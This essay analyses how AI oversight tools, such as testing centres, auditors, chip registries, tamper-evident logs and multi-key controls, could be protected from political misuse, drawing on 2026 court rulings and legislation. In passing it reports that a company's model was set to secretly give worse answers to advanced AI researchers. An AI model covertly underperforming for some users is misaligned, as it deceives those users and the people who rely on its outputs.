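Showing what each reviewer would lose by giving way is more useful than averaging their answers, because neither reviewer believes the average of 3 and 30 per cent. Vermeule does favour averaging. He doubts that anyone can quantify an optimal constitutional rule, and a Harvard Law School article on his book *The Constitution of Risk* quotes him proposing to ask people of sound judgement and "more or less average their views". At 3 per cent, choosing restricted over unrestricted capacity means losing about 0.7 points. At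 30 per cent, choosing unrestricted over restricted capacity means losing about 2.2. The reviewer who trusts the controller would therefore lose less by accepting restrictions than the other would by going without them.

American law has made it harder to keep opposing reviewers inside the government. Congress required the Federal Trade Commission to be bipartisan and protected its members from dismissal without cause. In March 2025, Trump fired both Democratic commissioners, leaving two Republicans. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that he had acted lawfully. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that officials who use the president's power must answer to him so that he can answer to the voters. The decision effectively ends the bipartisan requirement, according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*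 (2026).

A president could probably fire opposing reviewers at an AI agency in the same way. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) quotes an exception for agencies that exercise "no part of the executive power". A panel that only scores proposals and reports to Congress might fit that exception, and its members would be harder for the president to remove if Congress appointed them. The panel could not stop a bad proposal, but neither can the analysts who run robustness screens now.

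### Does the worst controller veto everything?

The obvious objection to this method is that someone can always imagine a terrible controller. If every screen includes an entrencher, and a new tool helps an entrencher, then building nothing will always have the best worst case.

The objection is right about maximin, which favored building no capacity in the example because of a single cell. It doesn't apply to the other rules. The regret rule also includes the 10 points that the public loses if a steward faces fast progress with no capacity. Expected value favors building no capacity only if the controller is more likely than not to be an entrencher.

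*Optimal Abuse of Power* (Vermeule, 2015) gives the fullest argument against planning for the worst official. Vermeule thinks a modern government should tolerate some abuse of power in order to provide other things people want from it. Preventing every abuse would cost too much, and the inspectors and prosecutors who police officials could abuse their own powers. Strict limits on officials also leave powerful companies freer to abuse theirs. And a government that never risks abuse will act too slowly for a fast-changing economy.

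Precautions can also create the danger they are meant to prevent. Vermeule (2013) discusses a court ruling that narrowed the president's power to fill posts while the Senate is in recess. The ruling reduced the risk of a president becoming too powerful but made it easier for a minority of senators to keep offices empty. In the Harvard Law School article, he adds that a frustrated president might eventually reinterpret the power so radically that no check remained. The same could happen in AI policy if officials who lacked a narrow power to deal with a dangerous model stretched a much broader one, as the Commerce Department arguably did in June 2026.

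All this supports counting the entrencher at a realistic probability rather than leaving him out, which amounts to giving him a probability of zero. Charlie Bullock (2026), writing alone about the plan he and Winter proposed, admits he can't promise that nobody will abuse the new authorities. He doesn't need to, but he would need to argue that the chance of abuse, multiplied by the harm, is smaller than what the public gains. The three-way score lets readers check that argument.

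Vermeule's case is weakest where abuse prevents its own correction. A government can search for the right level of ordinary corruption by tightening the rules after a scandal and loosening them when they become a nuisance, but it can't use trial and error on permanent rule, because it couldn't undo a mistake. So a veto for irreversible harm is worth keeping, but anyone who invokes it should have to explain in detail why it applies.

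### Counting political risk twice

Another objection is that planners already account for politics. Mengesha and colleagues, for instance, include scenarios about concentrated power, so adding a column for an entrencher could count the same danger against an option twice.

Counting the chance of an entrencher twice can change which option wins. Suppose that chance is 5 per cent, and unrestricted capacity beats restricted capacity by 3.3 to 2.8. If an analyst has already reduced the steward's average score for unrestricted capacity from 8 to about 6.7 to allow for an entrencher, adding the entrencher columns counts the same chance again. The total for unrestricted capacity then falls to about 2.4, and restricted capacity wins by mistake.

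To prevent this, analysts should score each cell as if they knew for certain who was in control. The steward's score then includes honest mistakes, delays and costs, but not the chance that the controller isn't a steward, which belongs in the probabilities. Similarly, if the list of scenarios includes "a faction uses AI to seize the state", the analyst should either remove it and let the entrencher columns cover it, or keep it only for seizures by people who never controlled the new capacity, such as company leaders.

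Vermeule's book similarly distinguishes first-order risks, such as a dangerous product, from higher-order risks that arise when institutions fail. A testing office is meant to reduce first-order risks, but its misuse is a higher-order risk. Counting only first-order risks leaves an analysis incomplete, and combining both kinds in a single score makes double-counting hard to detect.

### A procedure for analysts

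An analyst with a few weeks and a small panel of reviewers could proceed as follows.

1. List each tool separately, then any combinations that officials are likely to use together. Include a restricted version of each and the option of building nothing.
2. Decide how many years the tool will probably last. Choose a few scenarios for AI progress and at least three controllers: a steward, a racer and an entrencher.
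3. For every cell, write down what that controller would most likely do with the tool, then score the result for the public. Assume the controller's identity is certain, and remove any earlier discount for misuse.
4. Estimate how likely an entrencher is to build the tool if it doesn't exist and to remove its restrictions if it does. Use the same account of his political strength for both.
5. Ask reviewers from opposing parties for separate ranges for each controller over the tool's whole life, and for the effect of the tool on who wins power.
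6. Check every option, including building nothing, for harm that nobody could reverse. Anyone who claims such a path must say why courts, elections and other corrections would fail. Redesign an option that fails the test before rejecting it.
7. Calculate the largest regret of each option, and its expected value at both ends of the reviewers' ranges. Publish the probabilities at which the best choice changes, along with the scores behind them.
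8. Repeat the exercise when a new government takes office, when officials gain a new power over the tool, or when cheaper AI lets them do more with the same data.

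## Legal and organisational limits on repurposing

In the worked example, restricted capacity did well only if somebody could enforce the restrictions against an entrencher. Legislators commonly write such restrictions in seven ways, each of which depends on particular people to enforce it.

| Safeguard | Misuse it makes harder | Who enforces it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose fixed in a statute | A new boss gives the body a different job | Courts, if somebody sues | Officials stretch a broad word, or legislators change the law |
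| Limits on sharing data | Another agency searches the records | Courts and the agency's own staff | The agency shares first, and the victims find out later |
| Duty to publish and give reasons | Officials bury a result or act on a pretext | Courts, legislators and the press | Officials classify the material or write the reasons afterwards |
| Expiry date | Officials keep an emergency power after the emergency | Nobody needs to, because the power ends by itself | Legislators renew it without looking, or it ends at a bad moment |
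| Several leaders whom the president can't freely dismiss | The president replaces an official who refuses | Courts | Courts strike down the protection |
| Testing kept apart from enforcement | Officials use a test as a threat | Legislators, through the law and the budget | Both offices have the same boss, or the enforcers ignore the tests |
| Court review | Officials act outside the law | Judges | It comes too late, or judges defer to the executive |

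### Which limits existed in 2026

CAISI had almost none of these safeguards. No statute fixed its purpose or required it to publish, so a commerce secretary could change its mission and the White House could stop its reports. It had no enforcement powers, just as NASA cannot punish the pilots who report to it, but the commerce secretary oversaw both CAISI and the export-control office. A tester without power is less threatening to companies, but it is also easier for officials to ignore, as they did in June.

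The supply-chain laws that the Pentagon used against Anthropic looked much safer as written, but Hegseth announced his decision before his department had done the work those laws required, and the D.C. Circuit's majority excused the steps he had skipped. A procedural requirement does little to restrain an official if his decision can stand even when he violates it.

Officials gave outsiders even less to examine in June. In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, Dean Ball complains that there was no text to analyse, and that outsiders could not tell how serious the jailbreak was or exactly what officials had asked Anthropic to do. He contrasts this with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can refuse a drug only for reasons listed in its statute. The FDA must explain in writing what is wrong with the drug, and the company can appeal within the agency and then in court. Ball wants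 Congress to pass a law that binds the government as well as the companies, though he doesn't want an FDA for AI. A duty to give reasons would have let other experts check whether the jailbreak was as bad as officials believed. It need not have delayed the June order, since officials can write a page of reasons in an hour.

The tax-confidentiality statute did better because judges enforced it, but they did so only after immigration officials had received the addresses. A court order barring an agency from using data it shouldn't have doesn't erase what officials have already learned from it.

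Review took from weeks to more than a year. Anthropic won its first injunction within 17 days, but the main rulings took 171 days in Judge Lin's court and 200 in the D.C. Circuit. In the case over Trump's dismissals at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Supreme Court let the dismissals take effect after about six months and took another nine to decide whether they were lawful, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*. So whoever wins the first, provisional decision gets what they want for most of a year, even if they later lose.

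### Do expiry dates lead to real review?

An expiry date means that those who want to keep a power have to win the argument for it. Their opponents only have to block its renewal, rather than find a majority to repeal it.

The Patriot Act is the best-known American example of expiry dates on surveillance powers. Congress set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent in March 2006, and it renewed the other two in 2010 and 2011 with little change. By then, officials were secretly using one of those two, the provision containing the word "relevant", to collect phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed the programme in 2013. When the provision next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. In March 2020 the House, the Senate and the president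 could not agree on another renewal, and the provisions lapsed.

The same kind of deadline produced a routine renewal in 2011 and a serious reform in 2015. The difference was that by 2015 voters and most legislators knew how officials were using the power. This is one statute, and a reform might have followed the leak without any deadline. But it suggests that an expiry date works much better if the law also requires officials to publish how they have used the power before legislators vote on whether to renew it.

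Powers can also expire at a bad time. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about attacks. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, as the federal government was about to shut down, although nobody had decided that companies should stop sharing this information. Congress revived it six weeks later in the law that reopened the government.

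Legislators are proposing very different time limits for different powers. A federal AI bill drafted in June would override state laws on AI development for three years and extend the cybersecurity act through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A three-year power would come up for renewal under whoever wins the 2028 election, while Congress would not have to revisit one lasting until 2035 until after two presidential elections.

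### Whom the president can dismiss

Removal protection is meant to stop a president from removing officials from a testing body, as the White House removed Collin Burns from CAISI. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ended this protection for the FTC and probably for most similar bodies. In the majority's view, an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a law against private parties. The FTC did this by making binding rules, judging cases in-house and suing companies.

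The majority also made an argument against insulation that anyone designing an AI agency should take seriously. Officials whom the president can't dismiss come to depend more on Congress, so they are still subject to politics. The opinion supports this by quoting a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who is now a justice and joined the dissent. Voters also find it harder to know whom to blame when such an agency fails. And insulation can protect an agency that has been captured. If a president filled an AI commission with friends of one company and each had the seven-year term of an FTC commissioner, the next president would have to work with them for years.

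On the same day, the Court protected Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, holding that Trump's administration had not let her argue her case (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The central bank's protection survives because of its particular history, which goes back to the first Bank of the United States, and an AI agency has no such history.

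The ruling's scope is not entirely clear. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor predicted chaos, and the law professor Gillian Metzger told the ABA Journal that the ruling's language could give Trump direct control over nearly all federal employees. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court left open whether a president can directly dismiss officials appointed by a department head, a group that may include the director of CAISI.

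A testing body might still fall outside the ruling if it worked for Congress, as the Government Accountability Office does when it audits federal programmes. The Court suggested that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" may count as help with Congress's own work. But the body would probably have to rely on companies to share their models voluntarily, because compelling them looks like enforcing a law against private parties.

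Congress can also protect what an agency does instead of who runs it. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules about the procedures agencies must follow. A duty to publish test results would still apply after the president dismissed a director and appointed a new one. The new director could write blander reports but would still have to publish them.

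Congress needs to write any protections it wants before it grants a power. Justice Neil Gorsuch observed in a concurring opinion that a president would probably veto any bill reducing the power of agencies he now controls, so Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to take that power back.

### What several veto-holders cost

Congress could also require a quorum, or more votes than the president's party has, before a commission can act. On a commission with three members from one party and two from the other, a four-vote rule gives the minority a say even if the president can dismiss any member. A president could try to get around this by dismissing the minority members, but a four-member quorum would then prevent the commission from acting.

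Rules that require a minimum number of members before an agency can act would suit a president who wants nothing done. The Federal Election Commission needs four members to act and fell below four in 2025, which left it unable to decide enforcement cases. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules may stop an agency from acting quickly, or at all.

Requiring more people to approve an order makes abusive orders less likely to go through, but also justified ones. Suppose an order needs the agreement of n people who decide independently, and each approves a justified order with a probability of 90 per cent and an abusive one with a probability of 50 per cent. A justified order then goes through with probability 0.9ⁿ and an abusive one with probability 0.5ⁿ.

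| People who must agree | Justified order goes through | Abusive order goes through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 3 | 73% | 13% |
| 5 | 59% | 3% |

Five veto-holders stop nearly every abusive order, but also two in five justified ones. If the president chose all five for their loyalty, they would not decide independently, and an abusive order might go through about as often as it would with only one veto-holder.

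A law could let one official block a dangerous model for two weeks but require others to sign any extension. The June order lasted 18 days, so under such a rule someone outside the administration might have had to approve the last four.

### Bills to give CAISI a statute

Members of both parties want to write CAISI into law. In February 2026, two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would codify the centre and have it develop voluntary standards, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. The draft Great American AI Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would also authorise $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

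Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, a smaller bill that would put the centre into law, has got further. The House Science Committee approved it on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reports that a House rule capped the money the bill could authorise at $20 million. The bill would also order a study of whether to move CAISI out of the standards institute that houses it. Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

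Obernolte argues that it is unhealthy for every administration to set up its own new agency, and the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told him at a hearing in January that he supported codifying CAISI. But MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that Obernolte wanted the centre's model evaluations to serve as tools for each industry's regulators, while Kratsios wanted it to concentrate on standards that would help AI spread through the economy. A statute that fixes the centre's purpose would settle that disagreement, and later officials would find the purpose hard to change even if it turned out badly.

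Writing the centre into law would alone have made little difference in 2026. A president could not abolish the centre by order if Congress had created it, but he could still choose who runs it. The halt in its reports would have been unlawful only if the statute required it to publish. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting growth can conflict with safety. The Department of War would be an odd choice to host a neutral tester so soon after its dispute with Anthropic.

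### Auditors in California and Illinois

States have focused more on regulating private auditors. On 9 September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two laws that create an official category of AI auditor and a register of everyone who audits AI.

The law SB 813 creates an official category of "independent verification organisations". A state body, the Government Operations Agency, will designate organisations with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the company under assessment may pay the organisation at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency can end a designation for conflicts of interest, false statements, poor security or conduct that "reasonably calls into question" an organisation's integrity or competence. The organisations report every year to both the legislature and the agency, which is run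 by the governor's officials.

Companies don't have to hire an auditor. If a company that does is sued over harm from its AI, it can cite the audit, which the court must treat as relevant but not conclusive. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that the bill originally had the state attorney general designate the private auditing bodies for three years at a time. Courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Companies have less to gain from an audit under the final law, but a careless audit is also less likely to defeat a valid claim.

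Moving the power to designate auditors from the attorney general to the Government Operations Agency also matters, because Californians elect the attorney general separately, whereas the governor appoints the agency's head. A governor who wanted compliant or hostile auditors would now find it easier to get them. Newsom also ordered the deadline for the designation rules brought forward from January 2028 to May 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. His successor's officials will probably designate the first organisations.

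The other law, AB 1405, requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to be registered from 2029. Auditors may not check their own earlier work, or assign an audit to anyone who was responsible for its subject at the audited company in the previous year. They must keep their records for ten years. CalMatters adds that auditors may not retaliate against employees who blow the whistle. The agency can investigate an auditor, remove it from the register and refer it to the attorney general.

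State officials estimated in 2025 that an early version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The upper figure equals CAISI's ordinary annual budget. BSA, which represents software companies, called the scheme for verification organisations premature because the state had no general requirement for private AI audits.

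Illinois requires companies to undergo audits from 2028. This closes the biggest gap in California's system, where a company with something to hide can skip the audit. It also makes the choice of auditor more important, because a company that doesn't want a strict audit has a reason to look for a lenient auditor.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, signed the Accord on Super Intelligence, which also relies on auditors. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it morally binding. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the executives as endorsing self-regulation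 over government oversight.

| Checker | Who chooses it | Who pays | Who can get rid of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | The administration | Congress | The administration can replace its leaders |
| Californian verification organisation | The state designates several, and the company picks one | The company | The state can end its designation, and the company can hire another |
| Auditor under the Accord | The company | The company | The company |

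A president trying to entrench himself in power doesn't hire or pay the auditors under the Accord, so they are well protected from him, but they are poorly protected from the companies they check. CAISI is well protected from companies but poorly protected from the president. The Accord could still help a president pressure a company, because he can accuse a signatory of breaking its commitments without having to prove it in court. A company that needs federal contracts might give in.

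### One regulator or competing overseers

Amodei's plan for compulsory testing needs a public regulator, and the strongest reason to have one is that it can force a company to cooperate. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's register law, said the public can't expect industry to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Her law leaves the tests to private auditors, who don't answer to voters as a public regulator would.

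Ball prefers private bodies that compete under public supervision, an idea he takes from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. In her view, elected politicians should answer democratic questions, such as how much catastrophic risk a country will accept, and private overseers should compete to find good technical ways to meet the standard the country chooses.

Ball takes an example of each from Anthropic's Fable model. The company had set the model to secretly give worse answers to people doing advanced AI research, and stopped after complaints. Ball thinks people didn't need an expert to see that this was unfair. But assessing how dangerous the June jailbreak was required technical judgement, which hurried officials who already disliked the company were badly placed to supply.

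Competing overseers are harder for an entrencher to take over than a single office, and a company can leave one that has become corrupt or incompetent. But it can also leave one that is too strict. Esther Duflo and three other economists studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them from a common fund and had some of their readings rechecked. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. The same reform may work less well in AI, because a judgement about whether a model might escape control is much harder to reproduce than a chimney reading. Still, the study is better evidence than either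 side usually offers, and it counts against letting AI companies choose their own auditors, as both California and the Accord do.

Private overseers also need somebody to license them. The draft Great American AI Act would have CAISI do this and would require frontier companies to have a licensed auditor, though they would not have to follow the auditor's advice. An administration that disliked an auditor's findings could threaten to take away its licence. Giving CAISI this role would also make it harder for Congress to protect CAISI's leaders from dismissal after *Trump v. Slaughter*, because licensing is more clearly an executive power than testing is.

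If states stay involved in governing AI, anyone in Washington trying to entrench their own power would have to capture more offices. The draft House bill would override state laws on developing frontier models. Brad Carson of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation called this "a generational mistake", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Supporters reply that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. Separate state rules would certainly make companies pay for some duplicate audits, although California's law directs its agency to accept equivalent work done for other purposes.

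A licensing agency could copy the Gujarat reform by charging every frontier developer a fee and assigning its auditor by lot. Holding the draw in public would stop officials from sending a hostile auditor to a critic or a friendly one to a donor, but they could still decide which auditors were in the pool.

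## Technical limits built into registries and controls

Every legal safeguard needs somebody willing to enforce it, and someone trying to entrench their power can pressure or win over those people one at a time. Engineers can build limits into the tool itself that make some misuses impossible and leave a trace of others. A registry that has never held customers' names can't supply them, even if its director is loyal to the president. Engineers can also make a tool that answers only one question, keeps a log that nobody can secretly change, or works only with several people's keys.

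### Collecting less

A registry meant to identify everyone who can train a frontier model rarely needs the names of small customers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 mechanisms, including a proposal for cloud providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and trigger warnings as the total nears a legal threshold. The provider doesn't look at the customer's data or code. Officials checking for smuggling could store only whether a chip is in its declared country and discard the timing measurements used to check.

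Crude instruments can help too. In May, over 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how to check claims about AI systems. The organisers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), notes that power sensors give only a coarse picture of what a data centre is doing. This protects trade secrets and would also protect customers. But Ansari found no published estimate of how often power readings would cause other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, to be mistaken for AI training.

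Coarse data can also be insufficient to verify compliance. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that totals reveal little about whether a company is running a forbidden model or putting a permitted one to a forbidden use. Cankaya wants evidence that identifies every piece of work the chips do, partly because the rules may change. Planners who want to be ready for any future rule therefore have a reason to record everything, and those records would also help anyone trying to entrench their own power.

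Limiting what a registry collects protects only people whose chips are already registered. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and concluded that finding hidden chips is the first task to become infeasible as the compute needed for a violation falls. Satellites can reliably spot a site using more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. For smaller sites, governments depend more on informants, permits and power records. Two of the eight proposals also include monitoring where AI researchers work. A government could therefore collect very little from companies that declare their chips and still search widely for companies that don't.

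### Answering one question

Sometimes officials need an answer but not the records behind it. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. Ben is colour-blind and doubts that they differ. He holds one in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the balls, and shows them again. Ana tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess and would be right half the time, so her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. If she does get 20 right in a row, Ben has very good evidence that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

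An AI developer can publish a model's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the model file that changes if anybody alters the file. This commits the developer to one model without revealing it. The developer can then prove statements about that model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that the model produced a particular output, proofs that every step of its training used the committed data, and proofs of a single property of the training, such as a privacy protection.

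*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the enormous amount of computation needed to prove every training step. An auditor chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the finished model predicts them. Producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it took less than half a second. These timings cover only some of the model's operations. The strongest models also take up several terabytes, roughly a hundred times as much as a 13-billion-parameter model, which takes up about 26 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

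Even with faster computers, such a proof would cover only the model the developer committed to, so officials would need other evidence that the company's servers run that model. Similarly, a company could prove that the chips it declared did less than 10²⁶ operations of training, but the proof would not cover a data centre it left out.

A quicker method is confidential computing, which runs an agreed program inside a protected part of a chip. Lawfare describes a demonstration by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined in which the parties could inspect the code and then run it on private data from several organisations. IFP suggests that hardware could attest that a model had passed an evaluation without revealing anything else. Someone trying to entrench their power would then learn only whether the model had passed, and would not get a model they could use to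 watch their opponents. But everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer and its handling of the keys. Current versions are also typically unsuitable for the largest models, according to the AViD summary.

Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, hope that hardware of this kind will end the choice between intrusive oversight and none. Whether it does depends on who can change what the hardware checks for. In Cankaya's design, inspectors can write new screening programs and run them on old records. The design is meant for rival states, which can refuse to approve a program they dislike. A company under a court order in its own country has much less freedom to refuse. If its government outlawed some kind of political material, a new program could search last year's records for it. Deleting the records after a month would prevent that, but it would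 also help a company that had hidden a violation well enough to escape the first check.

### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

Hashes can also protect a record of what officials do. Suppose the registry's software logs who is searching, for what and why before it displays a customer's file. It then calculates a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the previous hash:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁).

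If somebody alters entry 40, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. Anyone who kept a copy of a later hash can see that the log no longer matches. Someone outside the agency has to hold a copy, because an agency with the only copy could alter the entry and recalculate the chain. A court and a congressional committee could each receive the latest hash every evening without learning anything about the searches.

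The log doesn't prevent a search. It helps only if someone outside the agency has the right to read it and a reason to object. An engineer who copies the whole database directly may also leave no entry. Such a log would still have been useful in 1943, when the Census Bureau had no record of handing 79 names to the Secret Service.

Cankaya applies the idea to data centres. Devices on the network cables would hash the traffic, and both the operator and a foreign inspector would store the hashes. Only the operator would keep the traffic itself. The inspector could later pick hashes at random and demand the matching traffic, which a sealed set of computers inside the data centre would check. An operator whose traffic was missing or didn't match would fail the inspection.

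Random checks work well against large-scale cheating. An inspector who examines 1 per cent of the records has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of 300 forbidden records, but only a 1 per cent chance of finding a single one. An official who looked up one journalist would therefore probably escape detection. However, a registry with a few hundred searches a year is small enough for auditors to read the entire log.

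### Several keyholders

For the most dangerous powers, such as switching off chips remotely, a record of misuse may come too late to prevent harm. A safer design gives keys to several people and requires a set number of them to sign before the power can be used.

Suppose there are five keyholders, any three of whom can authorise an action. Each has a 20 per cent chance of falling under an entrencher's control, and these chances are independent. He can misuse the power if he controls at least three, which has probability

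10 · 0.2³ · 0.8² + 5 · 0.2⁴ · 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%.

With one keyholder the figure would be 20 per cent. The arrangement is also more reliable in a real emergency. If each person has a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable, three or more will be unavailable only 0.9 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a single keyholder.

Now suppose that one political event, such as an election followed by a purge, has a 15 per cent chance of giving the entrencher all five. To keep each person's total risk at 20 per cent, the chance of losing any one of them in some other way must be about 5.9 per cent. The chance that he can misuse the power is then

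0.15 + 0.85 · P(at least three of five at 5.9%) ≈ 15.2%.

| Keys needed | Misuse possible, independent holders | Misuse possible, with the shared event | Proper use blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 15.2% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 15.0% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 9 | 2.0% | 15.0% | 0.1% |

Adding keys hardly helps if a single event can capture every keyholder. Cutting the chance of that event from 15 to 5 per cent, while keeping each holder's total risk at 20 per cent, would lower the chance that at least three of five keys are captured to 7.9 per cent. A judge, a state official, an opposition member of Congress and a university engineer would be harder to capture together than five agency heads whom one president can dismiss, though a president could still pressure each member of the more varied group.

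Requiring approval from several independent keyholders can also fail as a safeguard if a single server enforces the requirement. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026), a paper on the safekeeping of digital money, describes systems in which one server counts the approvals and then signs with a master key. Anyone who breaks into that server can sign without the keyholders' approval.

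Designers must also decide what happens when nobody signs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that do a fixed amount of work under each licence, then stop or slow down until the operator gets a new one. An entrencher who wants to shut down a critic's chips then has to block renewal, which is easier when more signatures are required. Suppose there are five keyholders and he has an independent 20 per cent chance of controlling each. If renewal needs four signatures, he must control at least two keyholders, and his chance of doing so is 26 per cent. If it needs all five, he must control only one, and his chance rises to 67 per cent.

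*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a control under which chips start a frontier training run only after all the parties have approved it. Requiring unanimity protects well against a reckless run, but it also lets any one party block a run out of hostility, which should worry the control's supporters.

### What people have built

Ansari rates the mechanisms from deployable now to speculative. The ratings are based on published work, so secret projects may be further along. Most of the mechanisms that are ready let governments monitor or restrict, while those that would limit what a government learns or does are generally less mature.

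| Design | Built or tested | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Nvidia's software covers over 100,000 chips | Strong protection against tampering, and an independent operator |
| Confidential computing | A joint test on several organisations' private data | Practical use with the largest models |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Some operations of models with up to 13 billion parameters | Affordable proofs for frontier models |
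| Tamper-evident traffic records | Network taps and hashing methods, separately | A complete device that has withstood hostile testing |
| Chip licences and off-switches | Detailed circuit designs | A working governance chip |
| Several keyholders for a training run | Nothing | A prototype, and rules for choosing the keyholders |

Location checks are closest to wide use, but experts disagree about how much they will achieve. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of servers to locate chips by timing their replies would cost less than $1 million over several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September report from Georgetown University's CSET, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that the checks have significant shortcomings. Nvidia currently runs its own system, but the report recommends that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

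For the traffic records, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* specifies a device that neither side would have to trust, and estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months. Designs built into chips are much further away. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a security system for AI chips. According to Ansari, it puts a second processor in a tamper-proof case to check what the AI chip does. Ansari reports estimates that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

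*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that work on the slowest mechanisms must start early. It adds that many of them would also serve domestic regulation, which is a reason for caution about who will control them. Equipment that a government installs for a treaty with China could stay in place after the treaty collapses. In November, American and Chinese researchers also called for more testing and for work on arrangements that both countries could accept, in Shih, Song and colleagues' *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026).

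### When a government orders a redesign

A government with the power to change the law can also order a company to modify its tools. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence shows how quickly software can be put to a new use without building a new chip. Nvidia introduced it in December 2025 to help customers monitor their chips' performance, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Less than a year later, it had also become a tool for Commerce Department audits of some foreign cloud providers, as CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports.

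Limits built into the chip itself would last longer. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) points out that new hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and that replacing what is already in use takes even longer. If the hardware required several keyholders to sign, a government that wanted to remove that requirement would face the same wait. It might not need to remove it, though, if it could order the keyholders to sign or get the same information elsewhere, such as from cloud providers' billing records.

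So technical limits mostly buy time, and they make it harder to change a tool in secret, since engineers and suppliers have to do the work. Suppose a limit costs the public c points a year in slower legitimate use over the tool's life of T years. With probability e, a hostile controller takes over during that time, and the limit holds him up for D years, preventing h points of harm in each. The limit is worth having if

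e · D · h > c · T.

If e is 10 per cent, h is 30 per cent, c is 0.1 and T is 20 years, the delay has to be longer than eight months. A setting that a loyal programmer can change in a fortnight doesn't provide that delay. A limit that can't be removed without new chips would easily provide it, if nobody could get around the limit.

The sum assumes that the harm never happens, but delay only prevents the harm if something, such as a court or an election, stops the controller in the meantime. Eight months would have been long enough for either court to give its main ruling in Anthropic's cases, and any two-year delay includes a congressional election. A controller who can ignore judges and cancel elections will eventually get his redesign.

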